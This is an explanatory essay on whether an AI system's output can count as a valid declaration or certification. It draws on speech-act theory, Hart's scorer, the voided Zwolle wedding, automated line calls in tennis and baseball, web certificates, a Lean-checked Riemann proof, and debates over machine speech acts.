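# Can an AI system's output count as an authoritative certification or declaration?

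## What turns a statement into a certification or declaration?

A declaration is an utterance that makes something the case because someone issues it under the right conditions. A registrar's words can marry two people, an inspector's certificate can make a lift legally fit for use, and an official's letter can entitle a claimant to a benefit. Each of these acts changes what other people may or must do. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to write many such texts, and some organisations let software issue them, so philosophers and lawyers have begun to ask whether an AI system's output can itself be a declaration. People often confuse whether such an output can be valid, so that the marriage, certificate or permission exists afterwards, with whether a society ought to let it be valid.

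### The Zwolle wedding

On 19 April 2025 a couple held their wedding in Zwolle, in the Netherlands. They wanted a relaxed ceremony and had asked a friend to officiate as registrar for the day. The friend asked whether they would laugh together, grow together, and keep supporting and teasing each other when life was bad. He then declared them "not only husband and wife, but above all a team, a crazy couple", in the English version given in The Independent's *ChatGPT marriage vows ruled invalid in the Netherlands, court rules*. A municipal registrar attended the whole ceremony without objecting, and the city entered a marriage certificate in its register.

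Article 1:67 of the *Dutch Civil Code* (2013), in English translation, sets out two steps for a marriage. The couple must first state, before the registrar and the witnesses, that they accept each other as husband and wife and will faithfully fulfil all the duties that the law connects to their marital status. Immediately afterwards, the registrar declares them joined in matrimony and draws up the certificate. In the Zwolle ceremony, the registrar completed the second step, but the couple had not completed the first.

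The public prosecutor asked the District Court of Overijssel to have the certificate struck from the register, and on 5 January 2026 the court agreed. Buren's *オランダ 判例速報* (2026), a law firm's bulletin on Dutch cases, gives the judgment in Japanese translation. According to the judgment, the friend had used ChatGPT to write the address. The couple conceded that they had never made the statutory declaration. They argued that the two registrars were at fault because they could have corrected the mistake on the spot, and they asked to keep their wedding date. The court said it understood what the date meant to them but could not set the law aside.

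The court considered whether the couple's answers meant the same as the declaration in the Code, without insisting on its exact words, and found too little ground for saying that they did. A looser text that still covered the legal duties of marriage might therefore have passed. The court reasoned that no marriage had ever come about, so the certificate had stood in the register by mistake. This was not an annulment, although Arab News and other outlets reported it as one.

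NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026) reports that the couple later disputed the part about ChatGPT, saying their friend had written the text himself and had only asked the chatbot whether it was legally valid. The legal result is the same on either account, because the ceremony lacked a statement by the couple, whoever wrote the text. An assurance from a chatbot or an official could not replace that statement. The couple recalled that a guest had asked the municipal registrar whether they should repeat their vows at the cutting of the cake, and that the registrar had said all was fine. A colleague later found the omission when listening to the audio recording. The couple have since married again.

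### Austin's felicity conditions

*How To Do Things with Words* (1962), by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, gave the classic account of how acts like this succeed and fail. Austin drew attention to sentences that look like statements but perform an act, such as naming a ship ("I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth") or making a bet ("I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow"). He called them performatives. Philosophers had long assumed that the purpose of a statement is to describe the world, truly or falsely. Austin wrote of the "I do" in a wedding: "I am not reporting on a marriage: I am indulging in it."

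A performative is neither true nor false, but it can go wrong. Austin listed six conditions it must meet to work properly, which philosophers now call felicity conditions. He did not claim that the list was final.

First, there must be an accepted procedure with an accepted effect, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances. A husband who tells his wife "I divorce you" in a country that does not recognise this way of divorcing is still married. Second, the people and circumstances must fit the procedure. Austin imagined a man who smashes the bottle against a new ship and names it the Mr. Stalin, though nobody had chosen him to name it. The ship does not get that name. The Zwolle wedding met both conditions. Dutch law has a procedure for marrying, and the prosecutor did not base the case on any objection to the couple's eligibility or the friend's appointment.

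The third and fourth conditions require everyone involved to carry out the procedure correctly and completely. Austin called incorrect execution a flaw and gave the example of a vague formula, as when someone with two houses speaks of "my house". He called incomplete execution a hitch, as when someone offers a bet and nobody takes it up. The Zwolle ceremony failed on execution, though it is less clear whether the failure was a flaw or a hitch. The couple answered questions with the wrong content, which looks like a flaw, and the ceremony skipped a required step, which looks like a hitch. Austin expected such overlaps and thought they mattered little.

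The last two conditions are sincerity and follow-through. Many procedures are meant for people with particular thoughts, feelings or intentions, and participants should actually have these and behave accordingly afterward.

Austin drew his main distinction between the first four conditions and the last two. If one of the first four fails, the purported act does not take effect, which Austin called a misfire. If sincerity or follow-through fails, the act still takes effect, but it is an abuse. Someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it has still promised. If a juror votes to acquit a man he believes guilty, the verdict is insincere but still takes effect.

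Dutch marriage law supports this. According to Arab News, the Zwolle couple argued that they had intended to marry regardless of the wording, but their sincerity did not help them. Under Article 1:71a of the *Dutch Civil Code*, a couple who recite the proper words only to obtain a residence permit are married, and remain so unless the prosecutor persuades a court to annul the marriage as a sham. Austin similarly warned against treating the spoken words as merely the outward sign of an inner act, because that view gives the bigamist an excuse for his "I do".

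In Austin's example of a misfire, a ship's purser conducts a wedding that the captain should have conducted, and nobody is married. Under Article 1:70 of the Code, by contrast, a marriage before an unauthorised registrar, or with too few witnesses, exists until a court annuls it. A spouse can lose the right to ask for annulment if the two have lived outwardly as a married couple and hold a certificate. The Government of the Netherlands' *Applying for a marriage to be annulled* (2021) lists both defects among the grounds on which a judge may annul a marriage. Each institution decides which defects void an act, which make it open to challenge and which it will overlook, so a machine's lack of authority to issue something does not by itself make what it issued void.

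The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1964 that Austin gave too much weight to ceremonies. As the encyclopedia article *Performative Utterances* explains the objection, a wedding works because people generally recognise that certain words from a certain person play an official role, whereas an ordinary apology or request is not tied to any institution and depends more on what the speaker means to convey. Certificates and official decisions depend on recognised official roles, as weddings do. Whether their issuer must also have intentions of its own is a separate dispute.

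### What a declaration creates

Austin's conditions help to tell whether a declaration has taken effect. His student, the American philosopher John Searle, focused much of his work on what a declaration then brings into existence. *Human Social Reality and Language* starts from the ways words can relate to the world. A statement is supposed to match the way things already are, while an order or a promise is supposed to change somebody's behaviour to match the words. A declaration does both at once. The chair who says "the meeting is adjourned" makes it adjourned by representing it as adjourned. Searle's other example is the line on American banknotes that calls them legal tender, which officials use neither to report a fact nor to give an order.

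A statement usually needs a constitutive rule behind it to work as a declaration. Searle uses this term for rules that create the activity they govern, as the rules of chess create checkmate. Table manners, by contrast, only regulate eating, which people could do without them. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C", and they can build on one another. Certain noises count as a sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, the promise counts as entering a contract, and a contract of the right sort counts as getting married. In Zwolle, the couple uttered sentences and, in the ordinary sense, promised each other something, but their promise did not count as entering a contract.

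The Y in the formula is a status, which carries a function that the object or person could not perform by physical make-up alone. A knife cuts because of its shape, but a banknote buys things because people accept it as money. Marriages, licences and debts are also institutional facts, which exist only because people accept certain rules. In Searle's account, the purpose of institutional facts is to distribute deontic powers, such as rights, duties, permissions and authorisations. Recognising a deontic power gives people a reason to act that does not depend on what they want. For example, if Searle has promised to give a lecture, he has a reason to get out of bed even if he would rather go to a museum.

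In the Zwolle ceremony, the couple promised each other affection but left out the clause in which they take on the legal duties of marriage. On this view, the omission was substantive, because those duties are deontic powers and make up a large part of the status of being married.

The case is also consistent with Searle's view that status depends on collective acceptance, even though the guests, the registrar and the city all accepted that the two were married when they were not. People can accept a rule and still misapply it. Emma Tieffenbach, in *The Sounds of Institutional Facts*, notes that Searle separates types from tokens, the general kind from the particular instance, to explain how people can take forged notes for money. Her own example is a football match in which everybody suffers a moment of amnesia just as a player crosses the line. In her view, the team has scored its six points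 even though nobody registered them. The reverse happened in Zwolle, where everybody registered a marriage that had not taken place. What counted was the rule that the Dutch accept for marriages in general, and this ceremony did not satisfy it.

Not everyone agrees that representing something as true can explain how it becomes true. In *How to Do Things Without Words*, J. P. Smit and Buekens offer a simpler explanation, that a declaration creates a new state of affairs because the speaker signals a commitment to act in ways that change other people's incentives. Their theory fits the practical side of certification well, since a certificate that changed nobody's incentives would hardly be worth issuing. It has more difficulty explaining the Zwolle case, where people had every reason to treat the couple as married until a colleague of the registrar played back a recording.

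Two features of Searle's theory keep the question about AI systems open. He says a group can confer a status without any prior rule, simply by treating someone as the boss, so acceptance may sometimes replace a formal appointment. He also says a status need not attach to a physical thing. Most money exists only as a record on a bank's computers, and changing the record changes how much money someone has. His theory therefore allows a computer to hold or alter the record, but it still requires people who accept the rule.

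### Finding a fact and making the finding count

Some declarations also assert a fact. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* calls these assertive declarations. An umpire who calls a batsman out asserts that something happened on the field and also makes him out. A judge who pronounces a defendant guilty asserts that the person committed the crime and makes the person a convict. A chair can adjourn a meeting without establishing any fact first. Institutions need assertive declarations because arguments about the facts have to end before the next step can follow.

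An act in the mixed class is both an assertion, which can be right or wrong and can be a lie, and a declaration, which can be valid or void. Austin had already noticed that the declaration can be valid even when the assertion is wrong. If an umpire incorrectly calls a batsman out, the batsman is still out, because the umpire's decision is final. Conversely, a spectator with a better view may call the play correctly, but that call has no official effect.

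A certification combines a finding with a status that others may rely on. A lift inspector examines the cables and brakes and concludes that they meet the standard. The certificate then allows the owner to run the lift and spares passengers and insurers from checking the cables themselves. An engineer with no appointment could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, but the lift would remain uncertified. If an appointed inspector overlooks a worn cable and issues a certificate, it stands until someone withdraws it.

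Under Article 1:78 of the *Dutch Civil Code*, a marriage certificate is in nearly all cases the only proof of a marriage contracted in the Netherlands. The Zwolle couple therefore held official proof of a marriage that did not exist, and it took a court order to remove it. The certificate did not make them married, because that requires the couple's own declaration. Institutions differ in how much they protect a mistaken certification or declaration. An umpire's call is final, but in the Zwolle case, in Buren's rendering of the judgment, the court held that it had to examine in full whether the certificate belonged in the register.

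A diagnosis is mainly a finding. Austin listed "diagnose" among his verdictives, acts that deliver a finding on evidence, alongside "estimate", "measure" and "assess". Saying that a patient has appendicitis does not give the patient appendicitis, and a neighbour who guesses it can be right too. A doctor's diagnosis is more than a well-informed opinion because institutions attach consequences to it, such as sick leave, insurance payments or access to treatment. For example, in the 2013 translation of the Dutch Code, two people aged sixteen or over could marry before eighteen if the woman submitted a doctor's declaration that she was pregnant or had already had a child. Being pregnant was not enough without the declaration. The doctor's statement "she is pregnant" is a finding in the consulting room and also serves as a certificate when she submits it to the registrar. Whether an AI system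 can diagnose is therefore at least two questions, because showing that its findings are accurate does not settle whether its output can serve as a certificate.

An approval mainly gives permission. Austin classed permitting and authorising as exercitives, acts in which someone exercises a power and decides that something is to be so. He contrasted the verdict "It is yours" with the executive "You shall have it". Under the Dutch Code, a minor who wishes to marry needs their parents' approval, but if the parents withhold it, a court may grant an authorisation in its place. The parents' approval is effective whether their reasons are good or poor, and even if they can't state any. Many approvals rest on findings, as when a regulator studies trial results before allowing a medicine on the market. But finding that a medicine is safe does not itself permit its sale, and a regulator may accept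 the finding and still refuse approval, for example because a better treatment exists.

The word "approve" can mislead because, as Austin observed, approving may be an exercise of authority or simply a reaction to what someone has done. A colleague who says "I approve" of a building plan has expressed a favourable opinion, while a planning officer who says the same may have permitted the building. When a program displays "approved", the word alone does not show which of these has happened. That depends on whether a rule gives the display an effect.

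### Two kinds of authority

The Polish logician Józef Maria Bocheński called the two sides of this division epistemic and deontic authority. He treated authority as a relation in which someone (the bearer) has authority for someone else (the subject) in some field. Bearers have epistemic authority when their reliability or mastery of the field gives others good reason to believe what they say. Deontic authority belongs to whoever is in charge and entitled to settle what others may or must do, whether or not they are the best judge of it.

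Epistemic and deontic authority are distinct, but the same person often has both. Institutions try to ensure this by examining doctors before licensing them and training umpires before letting them officiate. A finding depends on epistemic authority, a permission on deontic authority, and a certification on both. A chatbot that reads wedding vows and correctly reports a missing clause has shown some epistemic authority about Dutch marriage law, but this gives it no authority over the register.

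At the Zwolle wedding, by the couple's account, a guest wondered aloud whether the vows ought to be repeated. She was right, but nobody was obliged to act on her remark. The municipal registrar had the authority to stop the ceremony and correct it, but was wrong about the vows. Even the registrar could not marry the couple without their own declaration.

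## If an output is correct, why would it need authority?

People who disagree usually all believe they are right, so institutions make one answer final, whether or not it is correct. Even a very accurate machine would therefore need authority for its answer to be final, though a case like Zwolle might suggest that being right is enough.

### Hart's scorer

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a game with no official scorer. The players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. Then the game acquires a scorer whose rulings are final. A player who announces the score still applies the scoring rule as best he can, but his statement no longer affects the result. If it conflicts with the scorer's ruling, everyone must ignore it when working out who won.

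Hart thought the score is now whatever the scorer says it is only in the sense that nobody can challenge the ruling. The scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but he has made a mistake. Hart contrasted this with an invented game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is what the scorer chooses. In that game he could never be wrong, because his rulings would have no separate standard to meet.

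Hart was arguing against the sceptical view that the law is only what judges say it is. Nobody can appeal against a supreme court's decision, so calling it wrong changes no one's rights. Hart answered that judges, like scorers, take up an office whose rules they did not make and treat those rules as the standard for their decisions.

He admitted that final rulings can be wrong, because a scorer may be honestly mistaken, drunk or dishonest. A right of appeal can correct some of the scorer's errors, but appeals have to stop somewhere, and whoever hears the last one can also be wrong. Players can put up with an occasional bad ruling, but if bad rulings become frequent, or the scorer rejects the scoring rule, they are no longer playing cricket.

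Hart assumed that scorers are human, but his distinction between finality and correctness does not depend on that. A league could make a camera system's readings final, and they would still be right or wrong by the scoring rule. Better cameras would reduce errors but would not affect whether the readings are final.

### Line calls in tennis

Wimbledon did roughly this in 2025, when it replaced its line judges with electronic line calling. Cameras track the ball, and an automatic voice calls the balls that land out. Players cannot challenge these calls. The tournament added video review of some umpiring decisions in 2026, but, according to myKhel's *Wimbledon 2026 Brings Video Reviews*, it kept the electronic line calls final.

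On 6 July 2025 the system failed during a fourth-round match on Centre Court. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game when a backhand by her opponent, Sonay Kartal, landed long and the system made no call. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play and made a telephone call. He then announced that the system had been unable to track the point and ordered the players to replay it. Kartal won the replayed point and the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match. According to the BBC's *'Human error'*, the organisers later found that someone had mistakenly switched the system off on part of one side of the court for the whole game. It had missed three calls, and Helwerth had made two of them himself without knowing that it was off.

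The system announces only the balls that land out, so silence normally counts as a ruling that the ball was in. With the system off, the silence sounded the same but did not count as a ruling. Under the tournament's rules, if the system fails to make a call, the chair umpire must make it, and the players replay the point only if he cannot tell where the ball landed.

Pavlyuchenkova said that Helwerth told her afterwards he had seen the ball out. If he had, the rule required him to call it, and the replay was an error. Reuters' *Tennis-Wimbledon reaffirms faith in technology as umpire in line-calling storm rests* (2025) reported the club's view that Helwerth was following protocol, which would be correct if he had not been sure. The replay counted whether or not it was an error. The former champion Pat Cash, commentating for the BBC, thought the ball was so clearly out that the umpire should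 have called it whatever the machine did. Like Hart's players after the scorer arrives, Cash could apply the rule well, but his judgment could not change the score.

Tennis also makes only some rulings final. The International Tennis Federation's *Grand Slam Rulebook* (2026), which covers the four biggest tournaments, separates questions of fact from questions of tennis law. Where a ball landed is a question of fact. The officials on court decide it, and their decision binds the players and even the tournament referee. A player may appeal to the referee about how the rules apply to those facts, but the referee must accept the facts as the chair umpire states them.

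The same measurement can decide a point at one tennis tournament and have no official effect at another. At the 2026 French Open, Casper Ruud had a point to win the second set when João Fonseca hit a ball that seemed to go long. The French Open does not use electronic line calling, so the umpire inspected the mark in the clay and ruled that the ball had caught the line. Hawk-Eye, a leading ball-tracking system, then showed the ball as out, according to The Independent's *Why does the French Open not have electronic line calling?* (2026). At Wimbledon that reading would have given Ruud the set, but in Paris it was only information for television viewers, and the umpire's ruling stood.

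The ITF also tests line-calling systems in accuracy and match-play trials and grades them gold, silver or bronze. The ITF's *PlayReplay Electronic Line Calling system gets real-time silver status* (2026) reports that PlayReplay earned silver for live calls on hard courts in February 2026. That grade makes its readings believable, but a tournament still has to adopt a rule about their effect. For its 2026 outdoor junior championships, Tennis Canada's *Review Electronic Line Calling Procedures for Players* (2026) made PlayReplay's result final once an official had conducted a review. If the system could not produce a result, the original call stood. At Wimbledon, the umpire decides when the system fails to make a call, and the point is replayed if necessary, so the same technical failure leads to different outcomes under the two rules.

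### The strike zone in baseball

In baseball, the umpire behind home plate calls a pitch a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an area over the plate that depends on the batter's height. If it misses the zone and the batter does not swing, it is a ball. Since the start of the 2026 season, players in Major League Baseball (MLB) have been able to challenge these calls through the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system. Under the procedure in MLB's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, by tapping his cap or helmet within about two seconds and without help from the dugout. The stadium screen then shows where the pitch went, and the result replaces or confirms the umpire's call. A team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the call.

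If the system fails to track the pitch, the screen shows "Call Stands" and the team keeps its challenge. This happened in four of 88,534 cases during the 2025 spring trial.

The system tracks nearly every pitch, but in that trial players challenged only 2.6% of the called ones. Its other readings had no effect on the games, including any that differed from the umpire's call. An umpire's wrong call is therefore final if nobody challenges it in time. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports the overturn rate for the first season. Players choose to challenge the pitches they think the umpire missed, so the figure does not mean that umpires get half their calls wrong.

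MLB tried letting the machine call every pitch in the minor leagues. Full automation produced more walks and slower games, and it would have ended pitch framing, the catcher's skill of catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. Fans and players preferred letting players challenge the umpire's calls. The league accepted less accuracy than the equipment could deliver because accuracy was only one of its aims.

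The league also had to define the strike zone the machine would use. The rulebook defines it as a three-dimensional box. The ABS zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the player's height and its bottom at 27%. MLB had tested a three-dimensional version, but breaking balls nicked its edges and the calls seemed inconsistent. With a flat zone at the front of the plate, slow curveballs that landed in the dirt were strikes. According to MLB's *Joint Competition Committee Adopts Use of ABS Challenge Format*, the committee that approved the system had six owners, four active players and one active umpire.

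A pitch can therefore clip the rulebook's box, miss the flat rectangle and be called a ball on review, even if the cameras measure it perfectly. Whether that call is a mistake depends on which zone is the standard. Umpire Scorecards, a website that grades umpires, describes the new system in *Automated Balls and Strikes* as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". The site adopted the system's zone for its own ratings and expected umpires' measured accuracy to fall by a percentage point or two, mostly because the site would no longer allow them a margin of error.

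If Umpire Scorecards is right, baseball has changed its scoring rule, but the game has not become Hart's "scorer's discretion". The new zone has fixed measurements, so a badly calibrated camera or an incorrect player height would still produce a wrong call. That is why MLB has independent testers measure the players without their cleats.

### Certificates that software issues

Sports officials need final answers partly because spectators cannot rerun the play. Web certificates are a useful test of whether issuing a certificate still requires authority when people can check it for themselves, because ordinary non-AI software issues them in huge numbers and no person looks at them first.

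A browser connecting to a bank's website needs some assurance that the computer at the other end belongs to whoever controls the bank's domain name. The site presents a certificate, a small file that ties the domain name to a cryptographic key and is digitally signed by an issuer, known as a certificate authority. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit and the largest issuer, has automated the process of issuing certificates. A program on the website's server requests a certificate for its domain. The issuer's server replies with a random value, which the program must place at a set address on the site or in the domain's public directory records. The issuer's server then looks for the value from several points on the internet, so that an attacker near one of them cannot easily fake the result. If the value is there, the applicant evidently controls the domain, and the issuer's server signs the certificate.

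The test checks only whether the applicant controls the domain. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's name controls that domain, so they can get a valid certificate for it.

A browser can check the signature by arithmetic, but this shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the file, and anyone can create a key and sign a certificate for any domain. The browser also can't safely repeat the control test itself, because an attacker between it and the website could pass the test. Browsers therefore come with a list of issuers whose signatures they accept. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide who is on their lists, and they require issuers to follow common rules and submit to audits. If the owner of example.org signs her own certificate, visitors will see a security warning even if what it states about her key is true.

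The opposite happened in 2011, when an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, to sign certificates for Google's domains. Google had not requested them. The signatures were genuine, so browsers accepted the certificates until browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers. Several browsers now also require issuers to enter certificates in public logs, where domain owners can spot any they didn't request. The logs make the mistake easy to prove, but the certificate keeps working until it expires, the issuer revokes it or a browser maker blocks it.

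### What Lean established about the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof depends much less on who issues it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, with no human-readable paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

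Lean has a small core program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of Lean's logic. This check does not depend on how somebody found the proof, so mathematicians do not have to trust Claude, Alpöge or the many other parts of the software. They need to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to study and rewrite independently.

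Others began checking on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reran every file through the kernel and also used nanoda, an independently written second kernel, which found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems rest. The results came from the checking programs, although both mathematicians ran them with Anthropic's coding tool, which may make the checks look circular. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the work.

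These checks established that a formal statement follows from the axioms. The kernel cannot test whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Someone could give a trivial statement that name, prove it, and pass the checks. People had to settle whether the meaning was right, and they had started well before Alpöge's release. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they wrote a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

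The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof on four grounds. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's version, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

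The proof was already valid before the certification. The certification added a human judgement about meaning, which the kernel could not supply, and let mathematicians rely on the result without compiling 17 million lines themselves. It gave the finding the communities' epistemic authority. It had hardly any deontic authority, because no rule makes the communities' word final. If somebody found a fault in the formal statement, the certification would be no reason to dismiss the fault.

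Passing a Lean check does not win the million dollars that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for a proof. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the institute had yet to recognise the result. Mathematicians also want to understand why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein had begun a readable guide, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still left thirteen numbered hypotheses without outright proofs and relied on the Lean code for the rest.

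### Jülich's demand for a certificate

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a similar rule for AI systems that speak about public matters. A system could assert or deny a claim in a high-stakes field only if it can show a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Jülich adapts this idea from L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician who held that nobody may assert a mathematical claim without having constructed a proof of it.

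Reliability would not be enough, because a citizen needs grounds for the particular answer they receive, and an accuracy rate only describes a large class of answers. Jülich holds machines to a stricter rule than people because a journalist or expert is usually an identifiable person who can answer for a claim later, while a chatbot's verdict may reach the public with nobody to answer for it. Limiting the rule to high-stakes fields matters, since people routinely rely on accurate instruments without seeing the grounds for their readings. Players cannot contest Wimbledon's line calls, for example, which seems tolerable because little beyond the match depends on them.

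Each answer has one of three statuses: licensed assertion, licensed denial or *Undetermined*. The status describes what the system is entitled to say and does not establish whether the claim is true. A certificate can license a verdict only if it passes the auditor's check, applies to the case, and settles the claim one way under a standard declared in advance. If adequate certificates support exactly one side, the system may give that verdict. If they support neither side, or both, it must return *Undetermined* and give a reason, such as missing evidence, an imprecise measurement or a conflict between certificates.

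Jülich's "design lemma" shows what a system would need to do without the third status. Suppose the system is guaranteed to answer yes or no in every case within its scope. Suppose each yes also comes with a certificate that proves the claim, and each no with one that refutes it, and that a computer can check these certificates within set limits of time and resources. In any such case, the system stops with an answer, and its record must contain a certificate for that answer. A simple program can search this finite record for the certificate and return it with the verdict. These steps form a procedure that decides every case within the system's scope and proves each decision.

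Where no such procedure exists, a system cannot keep both promises. Its designers can let it give verdicts without certificates, have it treat a failure to prove a claim as a denial, or quietly drop the hard cases from its scope. Jülich prefers a fourth option, which is to keep the scope and return *Undetermined*. The lemma does not show that this option is best. Jülich defends it separately, arguing that the public should be able to see which questions remain open.

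In the main example, which is fictional, a cabinet secretary has leased public oil reserves on generous terms, amid rumours of gifts from the company. A citizen asks a chatbot whether the secretary is corrupt. The declared standard breaks the question into parts: he held office and awarded the leases, the terms were unusually favourable, he received a benefit worth at least $500,000, and he received it in exchange for the leases.

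At first the records establish only that he held office, that he awarded the leases, and that the benefit was worth between $300,000 and $800,000. If a certified range runs from *l* to *u* and the threshold is *t*, the system may report that the value meets the threshold when *l* ≥ *t* and that it falls short when *u* < *t*. The range from $300,000 to $800,000 meets neither condition, and there is no finding of an exchange, so the chatbot must answer *Undetermined*. Later a congressional committee publishes subpoenaed documents and finds that the secretary took the payments in return for favourable terms. The new records put the benefit between $760,000 and $840,000. Every part of the standard now has support, so the chatbot may assert that his conduct meets the standard for serious corruption.

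A denial would be harder to justify, because failing to find a corrupt payment does not show that there was none. The system would need grounds that rule out every payment and favour the standard covers. Public findings can be overturned in a way that mathematical proofs cannot, so Jülich does not claim that this example satisfies the conditions of the lemma.

The discipline can block a verdict that everyone knows is correct. *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* describes a cricket umpire who sees the ball hit the batsman's leg and carry to the wicketkeeper, who catches it. The batsman is out caught if the ball touched the bat first, and out leg before wicket if it did not. The umpire is unsure only about the touch, and so knows that the batsman is out but cannot give him out under either law. Jülich's rule has the same effect on a claim made up of alternatives, because the certificate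 must identify which one is true. This strictness may protect the accused in a criminal trial, but in a medical emergency it could delay treatment that the patient needs under either diagnosis.

### Choosing the standard and ending the inquiry

At the end of Jülich's example, the citizen accepts the committee's finding but asks who set the threshold at $500,000, and why. The certificate can show that the $760,000 payment exceeds the threshold, but not that the threshold was right. Jülich leaves it to the institutions that chose the figure to defend it. With a threshold of $1 million, the same payment would not have counted as serious corruption.

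A certificate for the threshold would need its own standard for judging thresholds, and someone would have to choose that standard too. Eventually this leads to a standard that people simply accept or that somebody has the authority to set. A committee chose the ABS zone by vote, and the tests for web certificates come from rules that issuers and browser makers agree on.

Mathematics also relies on accepted standards, but they are so widely shared that they are easy to overlook. One of the three axioms behind the Riemann proof is a version of the axiom of choice. In Lean, it implies the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, whether or not anyone can prove which. Brouwer rejected the unrestricted use of that principle. A strict follower of his could rerun every check, agree with every result and still not accept the proof as it stands. The kernel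 cannot settle that dispute. The certificate is enough for most mathematicians because they accept the axiom.

An output can also depend on authority through its evidence. In the corruption case, the crucial link between payments and leases depends on a congressional committee's finding. The citizen can check that the committee made the finding, but not that the exchange took place. Jülich concedes that if political interests had captured the committee, its finding could still qualify under the declared standard, and the chatbot would pass on a corrupt judgement with a certificate attached. The public could see where the claim came from and object, which is better than receiving an unexplained verdict, but they would have to take their objection to another body with the power to reopen the matter.

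Checkable grounds therefore reduce how much people must take on trust, and in mathematics they reduce it a great deal. They help less with deciding when to stop looking for an answer. Mathematicians could leave the Riemann hypothesis open for 167 years, but in a Grand Slam tennis match, a player who asks the chair umpire to verify a call normally has to get an answer and resume play within the 25 seconds allowed between points. Jülich describes a benefits office that must decide a claim by a legal deadline while its system still returns *Undetermined*. The office could pay, refuse, ask for more time or pass the file to a senior official. Even though *Undetermined* is the correct output, the claimant still needs a decision from someone entitled to make it.

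## Must whoever issues a declaration have a mind?

A claimant whose file comes back *Undetermined* needs a decision from someone entitled to make it. An office could write rules that give a computer this authority, but sceptics think such rules would fail. In their view, only a being with a mind can declare anything, so a machine could not act as registrar even if the rules appointed it.

Their argument concerns speech acts, which are acts that people perform by saying something, such as asserting, promising, ordering or declaring. It runs as follows:

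1. Anyone who performs a speech act must have certain mental capacities. Depending on the version, these are intentions, an understanding of the words, or the ability to take on commitments.
2. AI systems lack these capacities.
3. Their outputs are therefore not speech acts.
4. A declaration is a speech act.
5. An AI system's output therefore cannot be a declaration.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Most of the debate has been about whether AI systems have the capacities required for assertion, the act of stating that something is so. For certificates and permissions, it matters just as much whether declaring requires the same capacities.

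### The case against machine speech

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, starts from how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that nobody can learn what causes what from statistics alone. In church records from Murcia, Spain, for example, a day between 1600 and 1836 was 71% more likely to be rainy if the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records do not think the prayers caused the rain. Droughts made people pray, and droughts in that region also tended to end in rain.

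In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is higher than P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) need not be. The "do" stands for an intervention, such as arranging extra prayers to bring rain. Records of how often rain followed prayer cannot show what an intervention would achieve. To work that out, a learner must start with some causal assumptions, and Pearl thinks standard LLMs have none.

Tiehen then considers theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and so predict their actions. He adopts the leading view in cognitive science, that people do this with an informal causal theory in which, for example, beliefs and desires combine to cause actions. A system that does not understand causes cannot hold such a theory, so it has no concept of a belief or an intention.

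According to an analysis inspired by Strawson, someone who asserts that it is raining intends to make a listener believe it, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. A system without the concept of belief cannot form such an intention. Tiehen leaves open whether LLMs have simpler intentions. He imagines a church chatbot that writes "Please God, make it rain" whenever users mention a drought. The words suit a prayer, but the chatbot has no idea that anyone might understand them and respond, so it is not praying.

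LLMs do well on psychologists' tests of theory of mind. In a 2024 study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 answered 93% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 82% for human adults. These questions nest six mental states, in the way that "Ann knows that Bob believes that Carol wants tea" nests three. Tiehen replies that a model can pass by learning how words like "believe" and "want" occur together, without having any theory of the states they name.

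*Assertion and Belief* (2026) gives him some support. It tested twelve models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which sound absurd although they could be true. The models mostly recognised that something was wrong, but they seemed to recall a rule rather than reason about what the speaker must believe. Larger proprietary models may behave differently.

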